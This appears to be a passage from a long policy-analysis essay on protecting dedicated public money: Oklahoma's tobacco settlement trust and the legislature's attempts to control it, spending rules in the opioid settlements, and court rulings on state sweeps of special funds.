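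TSET now receives 75 percent of each settlement payment. Oklahoma's payments come to roughly $70 million a year, so the trust adds about $52 million a year to its principal, and it may spend only its earnings. In fiscal 2024 it held $1.858 billion and budgeted $77.7 million for programs, about 4 percent of the fund, according to the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust Fund v. Stitt*. After a quarter century of saving, the trust can spend more each year than it receives from the tobacco companies, and it could keep paying for programs even if people stopped smoking entirely.

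Two boards run the trust. A board of investors manages the money, and a board of directors decides how to spend the earnings. The rules for appointing directors are the trust's main political defense. Seven officials appoint one director each: the governor, the leaders of the two legislative chambers, the attorney general, the treasurer, the auditor and the schools superintendent. After the first group, directors serve staggered seven-year terms. No more than four may belong to one party, and every congressional district must have at least one. A governor who wanted to control the board of directors would therefore need years and the cooperation of several other politicians.

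The permitted purposes include tobacco-related research, prevention and help with quitting, but also health care generally, education programs that improve children's health, and services for older people. The constitution therefore protects the trust's money from the legislature much better than it ensures that the trust spends the money on tobacco control.

Legislators first asked voters for a large part of the money in 2020. State Question 814 would have cut the trust's share of future payments from 75 to 25 percent and spent the difference on Medicaid expansion, which voters had approved months earlier. Nearly 59 percent of voters rejected it, according to NonDoc's *TSET director resignation* (2026).

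### The 2025 attempt to control the board

The next dispute began in 2025, when legislators learned that TSET had an extra $150 million of earnings available. The speaker of the House told reporters that the trust was willing to help build a children's heart hospital at the University of Oklahoma. TSET's director, Julie Bisbee, replied that it had made no such offer, and the trust invited the university to apply for a grant through the same process as other applicants.

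Trey Caldwell, who chairs the House budget committee, then sponsored House Bill 2783, under which directors would "serve at the pleasure of their appointing authority," for at most seven years. Any of the seven officials could then have dismissed a director for a grant vote the official disliked. The bill did not change the fund's money or its purposes. The Senate passed it 36 to 8, Southwest Ledger's *State Supreme Court shoots down 2025 TSET law* reported, and it became law without the governor's signature.

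TSET sued before the law took effect, and in January 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court struck it down 8 to 1. The majority's main argument was that directors who could be removed at any time would not have the seven-year terms the constitution gives them. It relied on a 1913 ruling in which the court held that a city lawyer appointed for two years, but removable at any time, had no term at all.

The state's lawyers had two better arguments. They first argued that the constitution lets the legislature pass laws to "further implement" the trust. The court answered that such a law cannot contradict the provision it implements, and that nobody had shown how at-will removal would help the trust do its work. The lawyers also argued that because the constitution has no rule about removing directors, the legislature could supply one. The majority pointed out that other parts of the constitution do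 provide for removal, which suggested that the omission was deliberate. It left open whether a narrower law, such as one for removing directors too ill to serve, might be valid.

The dissenting judge, Justice Jett, objected that the case belonged in a lower court and that TSET had not proved any injury, since no official had yet tried to remove anyone. Jett did not defend the law itself. The majority thought the threat of removal was injury enough. Their view matters for any protected fund, because if a board can't sue until its members have lost their seats, it may have nobody left who wants to.

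### The 2026 attempts to change the constitution

The ruling left a public vote as the only lawful route, and Caldwell sought one through House Joint Resolution 1077. It would have abolished the board of directors and sent most of the earnings to education. Each year the investors would have kept 20 percent as principal, paid for the state's free-tuition program, and passed the remainder to a fund for schools, according to a legislative summary by Swadley. Caldwell asked whether Oklahomans preferred "commercials, billboards, sidewalks" or young people without college debt.

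He had some evidence for the sidewalks. At one meeting in April 2026, the trust's directors approved almost $1 million of fitness projects and postponed a decision on $5.5 million more, including trails and a playground in a sculpture park. The Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs' *Oklahoma Senate panel advances plan to redirect tobacco-settlement funds* (2026), from a conservative policy group, cites a House staff report that the trust had spent more than 15 percent of its available funds on administration. It adds that Oklahomans remain less healthy than people in many states that simply spent their settlement money. This last point is the weakest because Oklahoma's health might have been worse without the trust.

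The House passed the resolution in March, and House leaders described it as part of that year's budget deal. But some Republican senators opposed it. Randy Grellner, a senator and family doctor, defended the trust's support for rural doctors and nurses and called the plan "a slush fund they want to get their hands into."

In April a Senate committee rewrote the resolution so that it would transfer $1 billion of the trust's $2.2 billion principal to a new fund. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmakers unveil plan to tap $1B in voter-restricted fund* (2026) described this as an account lawmakers could spend down. The summary in BillTrack50's *OK HJR1077* (2026) describes a tighter limit, under which the legislature could have appropriated up to 80 percent of the new fund's earnings for health and education from fiscal 2030. Either way, legislators would have taken control of nearly half of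 the endowment.

The Senate's leader, Lonnie Paxton, defended this by arguing that voters elect legislators to represent them and that legislators also have good ideas about where the money should go. He was asking voters to decide, as the court had required. But the vote would have taken place on August 25 with the primary runoffs, which draw the state's lowest turnout. Setting a special date required a supermajority of legislators.

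The resolution died when the session ended on May 14. Two other proposals had already failed to advance. One would have amended the constitution to let officials remove directors at will, and the other would have moved 5 percent of the trust's assets to another health fund. The two questions that reached the November ballot concerned property taxes and the selection of judges (Graham, 2026, *Oklahomans reject changes to property taxes, judicial nominations*).

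The trust kept its money, but Bisbee resigned in April, saying she had done what she set out to do. According to *TSET investment policy on Oklahoma values draws legal questions* (Monies, 2026), a dispute began in August over the other board, whose new policy allows for "Oklahoma values" in the choice of money managers. A former attorney general warned that the policy could create legal risks, and the board hired a new manager while it waited for an official legal opinion. Trustees who choose investments for political reasons could reduce a fund's earnings even if they divert none of its money.

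### Do protected states spend more on tobacco control?

Maine spends the full amount the CDC recommends on tobacco prevention, and only eight other states spend even half of their recommended amount, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Maine's settlement fund is established by ordinary statute, so a state can spend heavily on prevention without constitutional protection. The Oklahoma and Florida cases show that constitutional protection does not guarantee high spending.

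Florida nevertheless does fairly well compared with other states. Adjusted for inflation since 2007, its constitutional minimum should now be roughly $90 million, a little under half of the $194 million the CDC recommends for the state. The states together spend 22 percent of their recommended total.

The CDC recommends that Oklahoma spend about $42 million a year on tobacco control. TSET's program budget for fiscal 2024 was almost twice that, enough to cover the full recommendation and leave $35 million for other work. Yet the state falls short of the recommended level in 2026. The trust's directors choose to spend much of its money on other areas of health.

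ClearWay Minnesota spent about $13 million a year on average, or a quarter of what the CDC now recommends for Minnesota. That is close to the current national average, though ClearWay was only one of the state's sources of prevention money.

Voters who protect a tobacco fund may already care more about smoking than voters elsewhere, and their legislators might have spent more on prevention even without the protection. There are too few protected states for statistical adjustment to remove this confounder from the comparisons.

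Comparisons within a state are more informative because the voters and the legislature are the same. Florida's legislature cut prevention to about $1 million a year when it was free to do so, and spent about $58 million once the amendment took effect. Public opinion may have shifted a little by 2006, but hardly enough to explain so large a change. In 2021 the same legislature abolished a health endowment protected only by statute and left the constitutional minimum in place. Minnesota's legislature likewise emptied its statutory endowments, while the court-supervised nonprofit kept spending.

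The Minnesota comparison is not quite fair, because the statutory endowments held about five times as much money as the nonprofit had received. A governor with a deficit of several billion dollars has less reason to fight a judge over the nonprofit's $200 million. But Oklahoma's trust held $2.2 billion when legislators tried to take control of its earnings, and the state constitution, with some help from reluctant senators, stopped them.

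## Opioid settlements, written to avoid a repeat of tobacco

In 2014 several American cities and counties sued the makers of prescription opioids, alleging that aggressive marketing had caused an epidemic of addiction. More than 3,000 state and local governments later sued manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies. The settlements total nearly $60 billion, according to *Methodology* (Minhee, 2026), a guide to an independent website that tracks the money. The companies will pay over almost two decades.

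LAPPA's *Opioid Litigation Proceeds* (2025), a survey of state laws by a legislative research group, describes the tobacco settlement as a cautionary tale. The tobacco agreement let states spend their payments on anything, so the opioid negotiators put spending rules in the contracts.

### The spending rules

In July 2021 three wholesalers, McKesson, AmerisourceBergen and Cardinal Health, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. States filed the agreement in their own courts as part of a consent judgment. Michigan Circuit Court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022) includes the text. The agreement's main rule is that "in no event may less than eighty-five percent" of the companies' maximum payments go to "Opioid Remediation."

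The agreement defines remediation as "care, treatment, and other programs and expenditures" that address opioid misuse, treat addiction or "mitigate other alleged effects" of the epidemic. An attached *List of Opioid Remediation Uses* (2022) gives examples and requires states to prioritize nine core strategies, including naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), medication for addiction, treatment in jails, care for pregnant women, and housing and other help for people in recovery.

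The floor leaves $3.15 billion of the $21 billion for other purposes, but about $1.67 billion of that goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers, so governments can divert only about $1.5 billion, or 8 percent of what they receive. Some later agreements set higher floors. The Michigan Association of Counties' *National Opioid Settlements Reporting and Spending Requirements* (2025) lists 95 percent for Walgreens and Kroger and 95.5 percent for CVS.

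By default, 15 percent of the wholesalers' payments to a state go to the state government, 15 percent to its counties and cities, and 70 percent to an account for future remediation. The state must allocate at least half of that account by region, with advice from a committee on which local members are at least as numerous as state ones. A state can set a different split by law or by agreement with its localities, as long as at least 70 percent still pays for future remediation. Nationwide, nearly half of all opioid settlement money goes directly to local governments, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *How is $58B in opioid settlement money being spent?*

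The agreement calls spending on anything other than remediation "disfavored" but allows it within the 15 percent. A government that does this "shall identify such amounts and report" how it used them, and the parties intended the public to see those reports.

### What the rules leave open

This reporting duty covers only spending that the government itself considers outside the definition. A county that counts police cameras as mitigating the epidemic's effects does not have to report them. The definition is broad enough to make that claim arguable, and the list of approved uses is expressly "non-exhaustive."

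Remediation also includes reimbursement for past programs, except in the 70 percent reserved for future remediation. On a plain reading, a state could repay itself for treatment it funded in 2015, count this toward the 85 percent, and spend the cash on roads. The states had argued that their tobacco payments reimbursed them for costs they had already paid, and the opioid contract allows such reimbursement with up to 30 percent of the money.

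The larger gap is substitution. The major agreements generally do not address it, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Supplantation in the Context of Opioid Settlement Funds* (2024). Blair County, Pennsylvania, reportedly spent about $320,000 of settlement money on a drug court, which is a respectable way to deal with addiction, but the county had already funded that court from other sources for more than two decades.

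The penalty for breaking the 85 percent rule is small. If a state ends up $100 million below the floor, the companies must first meet with representatives of the states and localities, and can then seek to reduce their payments by at most 5 percent of the shortfall, or $5 million. The state would still be $95 million ahead. The floor also applies to all 18 years together, so a state that falls behind can promise to catch up later. Only the states and the companies can enforce most of the agreement, though localities have some rights to the money, while families who lost someone to an overdose have none.

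The contract is still much harder to change than a statute. Michigan's judgment bars any modification unless both the state and the companies consent, so the legislature could not remove the floor with a line in a budget bill, the way Ohio's legislature removed its tobacco endowment.

### State laws and bans on substitution

LAPPA found that by November 2025, 39 states had passed laws on opioid settlement money and the other 11 had written policies. All but nine states had a dedicated fund whose balance does not revert to the general budget. A council approves at least some of the spending in 17 states and can only make recommendations in another 17. Thirty-three states require reports on how officials distribute the money.

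The Network for Public Health Law, citing a 2024 count by the nonprofit newsroom KFF Health News, lists 13 states that restrict substitution. Six are in the Northeast (Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey), three are a little farther south (Delaware, Maryland and Virginia), three are in the Midwest (Michigan, Wisconsin and Kansas), and the last is Nevada. Washington, D.C., also restricts it. Some of these rules cover only part of the money, such as the local governments' share. California bans substitution with money from its settlement with McKinsey, the consulting firm.

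The wording varies a good deal:

| State | Rule on substitution |
|---|---|
| Nevada | Money "must not be used to supplant existing methods of funding" |
| Michigan | Money must not replace government funds that the state would otherwise have spent |
| Vermont | Money must not replace existing or future funding, including Medicaid |
| New York | Same test as Michigan's, plus a yearly public report with information that helps prevent substitution |
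| Connecticut | Total funding must exceed the previous year's federal, state and local funding |

Michigan and New York's test depends on what the legislature would have done without the settlement, which nobody can observe. Connecticut's test only compares two years of budget figures. The state cannot release settlement money until its budget office confirms in writing that the addiction budget is at least as large as the year before. This is the strongest of these rules, although inflation will reduce the value of that minimum and the budget office is part of the administration that proposes the budget. Few other states have any specific way to enforce their bans on replacing existing funding with settlement money.

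Documents in six states, including Ohio and Colorado, require "future" or "forward-looking" spending. That may not stop a county from using settlement money to replace existing funding, since next year's salary for a counselor it already employs is also future spending.

Settlement money can legitimately replace some lost funding. The Network for Public Health Law gives the example of a state that buys naloxone with a one-year, $150,000 grant and uses settlement money to restart the program after the grant runs out. This is probably not substitution, because the grant would have ended anyway. Officials facing federal cuts can make the same argument about much larger sums.

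### New Jersey's hospitals and Washington's Medicaid bill

In June 2025 New Jersey's legislature allocated $45 million of opioid settlement money to hospital systems in the state budget. The recipients were Atlantic Health, RWJBarnabas, Cooper and Hackensack (Keating, 2025). Critics pointed out in Insider NJ's *Public Health Leaders Condemn New Jersey Legislature’s Diversion of $45 million* that this was about what the state government expected to receive from the settlements in an average year. The state's advisory council had published a plan for the money only weeks earlier.

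Attorney General Matthew Platkin, who had helped win the settlements, learned of the proposal shortly before the vote. In *Statement by Attorney General Matthew J. Platkin*, he objected that the uses "have not been identified" and that the settlements were not meant "to pad the State’s coffers." He took no position on whether the hospitals should get public money, but promised to check that they spent every dollar within the settlement terms.

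Greenwald, the legislator who added the item, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that everyone was welcome to "help craft this." Hospitals treat overdoses and addiction, so they could have spent all $45 million on approved uses. But his invitation suggests that legislators committed the money before anyone had decided what it would buy. That made the state's restriction on substitution hard to apply, because nobody could tell whether an unspecified program would replace an existing one.

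A Senate committee later approved a bill to restore the $45 million, according to *Senate Advances Bill to Restore Raided Opioid Settlement Funds* by the New Jersey Harm Reduction Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the diversion. Stamato's *Lessons for NJ in managing $1.1 billion opioid settlement* (April 2026) still called the state's record disappointing.

New Jersey's governor had a stronger case for using the money differently. Announcing grants recommended by the advisory council, the state said it was paying for existing programs "at acute risk of closure" that had no other funding available while federal money was tight. The settlement kept these programs open. In December 2025, the State of New Jersey (2025) put its total investment in addiction programs at more than $324 million.

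Washington, D.C., went further in its budget for fiscal 2027. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) reports that the city had always paid its share of Medicaid from general revenue, but moved part of this multimillion-dollar annual cost to its opioid money. The city expects a little over $100 million from the settlements in all. At a heated meeting in July 2026, its advisory commission debated whether the change was proper. The best argument for it is that Medicaid is the largest payer for addiction treatment, and a city short of revenue might otherwise have to cut care. But unless the city can show that it would have made those cuts, it looks like it is just replacing general revenue with settlement money, which D.C. has a rule against.

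Other governments have used or sought settlement money for bills of this kind. At least nine West Virginia counties have spent more than $3.5 million of the money on regional jail bills, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid settlement funds misused nationwide*. In 2025, lawmakers in Nevada, which bans substitution, considered using $5 million for a welfare program, according to the group's *States eye opioid money amid federal funding cuts*.

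New York has had trouble finding someone to enforce the rules. Its governments' share of the settlements is about $3.1 billion, and localities control 46 percent of it, according to MindSite News' *Little Accountability for the Billions in Opioid Fund Spending* (2026). Local officials have spent settlement money on surveillance cameras and goggles that simulate drunkenness. HealthDay's *Agencies in New York and beyond pass the buck on opioid* reported that these purchases were probably legal, and that state agencies often sent families who complained to other agencies.

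### How governments have spent the money

State and local governments spent about $3.7 billion of opioid settlement money in 2025, according to the best national count, by KFF Health News, the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and Shatterproof, an addiction charity (Pattani, 2026, *Local Governments Are Winning Opioid Settlements. How Do They Spend the Money?*). Large amounts went to treatment, recovery housing and other uses that public health researchers generally support.

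The team examined about 17,500 expenditures and found some with little connection to addiction. Camden, New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting, and Carmel, Indiana, spent $130,000 on surveillance cameras. Mullens, West Virginia, used at least $84,000 for insurance, vehicle repairs and other ordinary city costs, and a county in the same state spent $36,200 on a pickleball court. Together, these four examples total about $400,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the year's spending.

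Larger sums are harder to classify. *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) reports that governments put more than $340 million of settlement money into housing in 2025. Connecticut's $58.6 million program gives people with addictions a rental voucher and a case manager, while some other housing projects have no clear link to the opioid crisis. *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) reports that Louisiana's sheriffs, who receive that share of the state's settlement money, have spent millions on police equipment and technology.

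KFF Health News' *Opioid Settlement 2024 Expenditures Methodology* (2025) explains how the team compiled the previous year's count. Researchers searched government websites and filed records requests. They counted an expenditure if the record gave a dollar amount and either a recipient or a specific activity. The 2025 edition probably used much the same method.

The database's total for a year could be too high, because it often had to include money that a government had committed but not yet paid. It counts a three-year commitment in full in the first year, and where a state reported only by fiscal year, it includes two fiscal years for one calendar year. But it omits local spending that no state-level report recorded. It does not assess the quality of the programs, and it comes with a warning not to compare one year's database with another's.

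Public reporting had very large gaps at first. Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash* reports that governments received more than $6 billion in 2022 and 2023, about a third of which could not be traced. Minhee now sorts state reporting into ten grades. The best is for an interactive public dashboard, and the second worst is for money that only journalists and other outsiders have traced.

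### Did the contracts improve on tobacco?

The opioid terms have very probably worked better so far than the tobacco terms did. States gave only a few percent of their early tobacco money to tobacco control and openly used much of the rest to cover deficits. To do that with opioid money, officials have to call the spending remediation, report it as an exception or hide it through substitution. When New Jersey's legislature took $45 million, the attorney general could object that a contract limited how the money could be spent. No one could make that argument about most tobacco money.

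The settlement contracts may not deserve all the credit for protecting the opioid money so far. Many states passed their own laws, and advocates and reporters who remembered tobacco watched the spending from the start. It is also too early to tell whether the protection will last. Tobacco prevention spending rose for the first few years too, then fell when state budgets weakened. The first opioid payments arrived while governments still had federal pandemic aid. That aid is now running out and Congress has approved large cuts to Medicaid, so the pressure to use settlement money to replace existing funding is likely to grow.

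The existing data cannot show how much substitution has already happened. The KFF Health News database would record $1 million for a county's treatment program as treatment whether the county had expanded the program or just stopped paying for it from taxes. Only a comparison of total addiction spending before and after the settlements would distinguish the two. Connecticut has to make a version of this comparison every year, but the national trackers do not include one.

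## Transfers out of state special funds and what the courts allowed

The opioid settlements came with a contract, but most state special funds rest only on a statute. Their money comes from small compulsory charges, such as motorcycle registration fees, fuel surcharges and yearly assessments on doctors. When a recession cuts tax revenue, legislators sweep the balances. Arizona took money from 104 funds in a single 2008 bill, according to *Arizona Farm Bureau Federation v. Brewer* (2010), the law firm Osborn Maledon's summary of one of the lawsuits that followed.

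Payers, taxpayers and one fund's own board have gone to court over such sweeps. Six rulings cover most of the arguments they have tried:

| Ruling | Money taken | Main claim | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2010 | $200 million from a malpractice fund | Taking of property | Stopped | The fund was an irrevocable trust for named beneficiaries |
| New Hampshire, 2010 | $110 million from a malpractice insurer | Broken contract | Stopped | Policies promised doctors the benefit of any surplus |
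| Arizona, 2009 | $7 million from a children's fund | Breach of a constitutional limit | Stopped | Voters had created the fund, and the sweep lacked a three-fourths vote |
| Colorado, 2008 | $442 million from 31 funds | Tax without a public vote | Allowed | The charges were fees when the state imposed them |
| Illinois, 2011 | $1.2 million from a motorcycle safety fund | Taking of property | Allowed | The fees were public money |
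| Connecticut, 2020 (federal court) | About $150 million from energy funds | Broken contract | Allowed | Customers had no contractual right to control the money |

### How a budget bill sweeps a fund

The Illinois case shows most clearly how these transfers work, because Justice Burke (2011), in *A.B.A.T.E. of Illinois, Inc. v. Quinn*, quoted each law. From 1982 Illinois put $4 of every annual motorcycle registration fee into a fund for rider safety courses. In January 1992 an emergency budget law declared that the fund had more money than it needed and took $200,000. Legislators evidently reconsidered, and that December they overrode the governor's veto to make the fund "a trust fund outside of the State treasury" and deleted the wording that had allowed transfers.

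This lasted about ten years. The budget law for fiscal 2004 cited a fiscal emergency and listed funds with the amount to be transferred from each, including $1,000,000 from the motorcycle fund. The transfers were to take place "notwithstanding any other provision of law to the contrary." That phrase made the sweep easy because the legislature did not have to repeal the motorcycle law or debate rider safety.

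A second provision went further by letting the state's budget director move money from any fund the treasurer held, without naming the funds or setting the amounts. A year later the legislature gave this power to the governor until mid-2007, and in June 2006 Governor Rod Blagojevich used it to order another $296,000 transferred out of the motorcycle fund.

Legislators can also amend a list of fund transfers they have already passed. The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1188* (2009) amended a set of 2008 transfers that an earlier 2009 law had already amended.

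The Illinois motorcycle fund held $10.8 million in August 2011, several times what the state had taken, so the sweeps probably did not keep anyone from taking a riding course. A balance that large suggests the state was collecting too much for the courses or spending too little on them. Either way, riders had reason to complain that the state could have cut the fee.

In Colorado, a sweep raised what people paid, because many charges rise automatically when a fund runs low. Between 2001 and 2004 the state moved more than $442 million out of 31 funds, including one for waste tire cleanup, according to the Colorado Supreme Court's opinion in *Barber v. Ritter* (2008). One plaintiff, Rick Kerber, delivered fuel and paid a surcharge on each tankload into a fund for cleaning up leaking storage tanks. The state took $4 million from that fund. About nine months later its balance fell below $5 million,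 and the surcharge rose from $50 to $75.

The largest sums came from Colorado's workers' compensation funds, which lost nearly $400 million before the state restored $221.5 million. Insurers paid into these funds through a 3.818 percent surcharge on premiums, which was to end once the funds had enough in reserve. A paint company among the plaintiffs argued that without the transfers the surcharge would have ended in July 2004. The company paid about $400,000 a year in premiums, so if its insurer passed on the full cost, the extra surcharge came to roughly $15,000 a year. In effect, employers were paying again for reserves they had already funded, because the state had moved the earlier money into its general budget.

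### Who owns the balance

To practice in Wisconsin, doctors must pay a yearly assessment into the Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund. The fund pays the part of a malpractice award that exceeds the doctor's own insurance, which must cover at least $1 million per claim. In its 2007 budget, the legislature moved $200 million from this fund to a Medicaid account, and the state medical society and one of its doctors sued.

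They lost in the trial court, which decided that the medical society had no property interest in the fund. The state's highest court reversed that ruling 5 to 2, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2010). The majority in *Wis. Med. Soc'y Inc v. Morgan* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2010) relied on a sentence the legislature added in 2003, under which the fund is "held in irrevocable trust for the sole benefit of" participating doctors and people with valid claims. The same passage bars the state from using the money for any other purpose.

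The fund was labeled a trust, and the court found that its structure and purpose also met the ordinary legal requirements for one. The doctors therefore had equitable title, meaning that the state held the money but the doctors had the right to benefit from it. They were entitled to have the whole fund kept secure, to have its investment earnings used to hold down their assessments, and to have large awards paid to injured patients. The sweep infringed all of these rights, so it took private property without compensation, which the constitution forbids.

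No contract was necessary, because a property interest in a state fund can come directly from the wording of a statute and the nature of the trust it creates, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's official notes on the ruling. The statute therefore protected this money, although statutes had failed to protect funds in Ohio and Minnesota. The legislature could still have abolished the fund for the future, but it could not take back money it had already put in trust for somebody else.

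The court ordered the state to replace the $200 million with lost earnings and interest, but set no deadline. American Medical News (2011) reported that legislators and the medical society were still working out the interest a year later, when the legislature took up a bill to repay the debt. By then, the state was allowing for a total repayment of up to $235 million.

The Illinois motorcyclists cited the Wisconsin ruling when their case reached their state's highest court the following year. They argued that their fees were private money the state merely held for them or, failing that, that the 1992 law had made the fund an irrevocable trust. Six of the seven justices rejected both arguments.

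On the first point, Burke noted that riders paid the state to register their motorcycles and did not pay a separate safety charge. The legislature then assigned a percentage of the registration revenue to the fund. The money was public when the state received it and stayed public. The law allowed private donations to the fund, but nobody had made any. A donor might have had a better claim.

The trust argument was harder. A private trust generally cannot be canceled unless its creator reserved the right to cancel it, and the 1992 law reserved no such right. Burke held that where the founding document is silent, a court must determine what its author intended. The 1992 legislature had not said that the trust was irrevocable, and its debates did not settle the matter. The court's official summary also relies on the "plenary authority" of later legislatures, so calling the trust irrevocable in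 the law might not have protected the fund.

Ohio's court had reached a similar result with its tobacco endowment in 2010. One adjective helped Wisconsin's doctors win, but I think their position was also stronger in substance. They had paid for cover against their own legal liability, and they and their patients would have been exposed if the fund could not pay. An Illinois rider, by contrast, had paid for a registration, whether or not he ever took a course.

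NPR Illinois (2012) reported after the ruling that repeated sweeps had left groups that rely on such revenue "wondering how special the funds really are." Illinois law gave the funds little special protection.

### What the state had promised the payers

New Hampshire's doctors won by relying on their insurance policies instead. In 1975 the state's insurance commissioner set up an association to sell malpractice insurance because doctors had trouble buying it elsewhere. By 2009 it insured about 900 of the state's 11,000 health care providers and had assets of $152 million. The insurance department judged that a surplus of $55 million would be enough. The legislature then ordered the association to give $110 million, in three installments, to programs that help poorer people get health care.

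Every policy had the words "Assessable and Participating" in its title, meaning that the association could charge policyholders extra if it ran short and that they shared in the earnings if it did well. The rules incorporated into the policies allowed the board to use excess money only to reduce future charges or to distribute it to the insured providers. The state had never put any money in and had no duty to cover a loss.

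Justice Conboy (2010), in *Tuttle v. New Hampshire Medical Malpractice Joint Underwriting Association*, found that these terms gave policyholders a contractual right to have any surplus used for their benefit. The state's lawyers objected that doctors could only hope for dividends, since the board decided whether to pay them. That was true of dividends, but the doctors benefited from either of the two uses the rules permitted. The lawyers also argued that the state could change insurance regulations at any time. Conboy replied that it could do so for new policies, but that existing policies carried the rules in force when the doctors bought them.

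A state may sometimes break a contract for the public good, so the court next had to decide whether the sweep was "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose." Health care for poor people is plainly important. But courts are less trusting when the state itself gains from breaking the contract because, as Conboy wrote, quoting an earlier ruling, a government "can always find a use for extra money."

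The sweep failed because the legislature had not acted in an emergency, did not plan to repay the money, and had apparently not considered any other way to pay for the programs. Another reason was that no one had established that the association had $110 million to spare. The department based its estimate on a report that carried a warning that it was not necessarily suitable for any purpose other than the association's own planning, and the department conceded that it had done no formal actuarial study.

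The Laconia Daily Sun reported that the decision was 3–2 and that the state, which had already counted the $110 million in its budgets, now had to replace it or cut spending. The ruling left the board to decide what to do with the surplus, so the doctors did not receive any money from the ruling itself. They sued the association again that July, according to a later order from the New Hampshire Judicial Branch (2021).

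Conboy supported her reading with two New York cases with opposite outcomes. In 1985 New York's highest court let the state take $190 million from its own insurance fund. There the state alone was liable for claims, policyholders never had to make up a loss, and the fund could choose whether to pay dividends. In 1991 the same court stopped a transfer from another fund, because the law had provided that income on contributions would go back to the contributors or count toward what they owed next. A rule of thumb from these cases is that people who pay into a fund can usually defend its balance if they must cover its losses and the state has expressly promised them its gains, but usually can't if they only pay in.

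Electricity customers in Connecticut pay charges on their bills that the state earmarks for energy efficiency and clean energy. In 2017, after a long budget fight, the legislature voted to move about $150 million of this money into the general fund over two years. Customers and energy-efficiency businesses sued in federal court. In 2020, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, ruled against them in *Colon de Mejias v. Lamont*.

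The plaintiffs argued that the utilities' tariffs, the published terms on which a utility sells power, were contracts that the state had impaired. The court held that the customers had no contractual right that prevented the state from transferring the money. A tariff can require customers to pay a charge for energy efficiency without including a promise that the state will not take the proceeds. The New Hampshire case came out differently because the policies there contained a promise about the surplus itself. Most people who pay an earmarked charge are in the same position as the electricity customers, since a phone bill or a license renewal almost never includes a promise about where the money will go.

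### When a fee becomes a tax

Since 1992, an amendment to Colorado's constitution known as the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR) has required a public vote on any new tax, tax increase or change in tax policy that brings in more revenue. A fee needs no such vote. Plaintiffs in Colorado argued that a fee becomes a tax once the state spends it on general government, so each transfer was a tax that voters had never approved.

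The Colorado Supreme Court held that whether a charge is a fee or a tax depends on why the legislature imposed it, not on how the state later spent the money. If the original law shows that the main purpose was to pay for a service to the people charged, the charge is a fee and remains one after a sweep. A charge of $75 a load on fuel distributors that met this test would still be a fee if the state spent the money on prisons, though most distributors would understandably call it a tax.

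The court also gave an accounting reason. Colorado's constitution limits the total revenue the state may keep, and fees count toward that limit when the state collects them. Moving a fee from one account to another brings in no new revenue, so counting the transfer as revenue would mean counting the same dollar twice.

I find the accounting reason persuasive and the main one less so. The court had to distinguish its earlier ruling on a Fort Collins street maintenance fee, which upheld the fee but struck down a clause that let the city move any excess into other funds. The clause failed because the city had announced from the start that it might spend the money elsewhere. Colorado's legislature had announced no such plan when it created its funds, so its transfers were lawful. Under this test, a legislature is better off not disclosing plans to transfer the money, or not making any until the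 next recession.

The test still sets some limits. The court noted that a charge may in effect be a tax if its rate is unreasonably high compared with the cost of the service. The Colorado Attorney General (2014) advised against further transfers from the fund that holds medical marijuana program fees. The legislature had made one in 2010, during a downturn, and the Attorney General warned that repeated transfers would make the fees look more like a tax. Yearly transfers from the same fund are therefore harder to defend than a single transfer in an emergency.

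Three of the Colorado funds had "trust fund" in their names, including one for children and one for unclaimed property. The lower appeals court had wanted more evidence about how these funds worked. The supreme court said this made no difference, because the legislature's power over spending lets it revoke or amend a public trust without voter approval. No justice dissented from the result, though three of the seven did not join the main opinion. The court also said it did not want to make the state return nearly half a billion dollars unless the constitution required it.

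The plaintiffs did win one point, that ordinary taxpayers may challenge a sweep even of funds they have never paid into. The lower court remarked that if taxpayers could not bring the case, it was hard to say who could. Without that ruling, the case might have collapsed. Kerber's own claim ended when the state repaid the storage tank fund in 2006. Another plaintiff, the real estate broker Douglas Barber, had faced a $31 fee to refill a fund from which the state took $3.2 million, but the legislature abolished that fund before he had to pay. The paint company could not sue on its own account because, formally, its insurer had paid the surcharge.

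### Arizona's voters and Arizona's lettuce growers

The same recession led to two sweeps in Arizona, one that the courts stopped and one that they allowed. In 2006 voters there approved a tobacco tax to pay for the health and education of young children and created a board to run the programs. Early in 2009 the legislature, facing a deficit, voted by a simple majority to order the transfer of $7 million in interest that the fund had earned.

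The board went directly to the state supreme court. It relied on the Voter Protection Act, which voters had added to the constitution in 1998 because they thought legislators rewrote ballot measures too freely. Under the act, the legislature can divert money that a ballot measure has set aside only if three-fourths of each chamber agree and the diversion "furthers the purposes" of the measure. Because of the second condition, even a unanimous legislature could not use the children's money to cover a shortfall in the general budget.

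The 2006 measure credits interest to the fund's accounts "except as otherwise provided by law," and the state's lawyers argued that a budget bill was such a law. Justice Ryan, in *Arizona Early Childhood Development & Health Board v. Brewer*, read the exception much more narrowly. In context, it only let the legislature decide which of the fund's own accounts should get the interest. Voters had wanted dedicated funding for children, and it would have been strange for them to leave the interest open to anyone who needed it. The court unanimously ordered the state to return the $7 million, plus whatever the money would have earned in the meantime.

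The lawyers' argument failed, but it should worry people who draft such measures, because six words of a kind common in statutes were enough to start a lawsuit that reached the state's highest court.

The 2008 sweep of 104 funds took about $160,000 from three small funds that pay for research on iceberg lettuce, citrus and grain. Farm groups sued and won in the trial court, but Arizona's court of appeals reversed the ruling in 2010. According to Osborn Maledon, the appeals court identified three situations in which the legislature cannot sweep a fund: the constitution expressly forbids it, voters set the money aside by initiative, or the money belongs to someone else.

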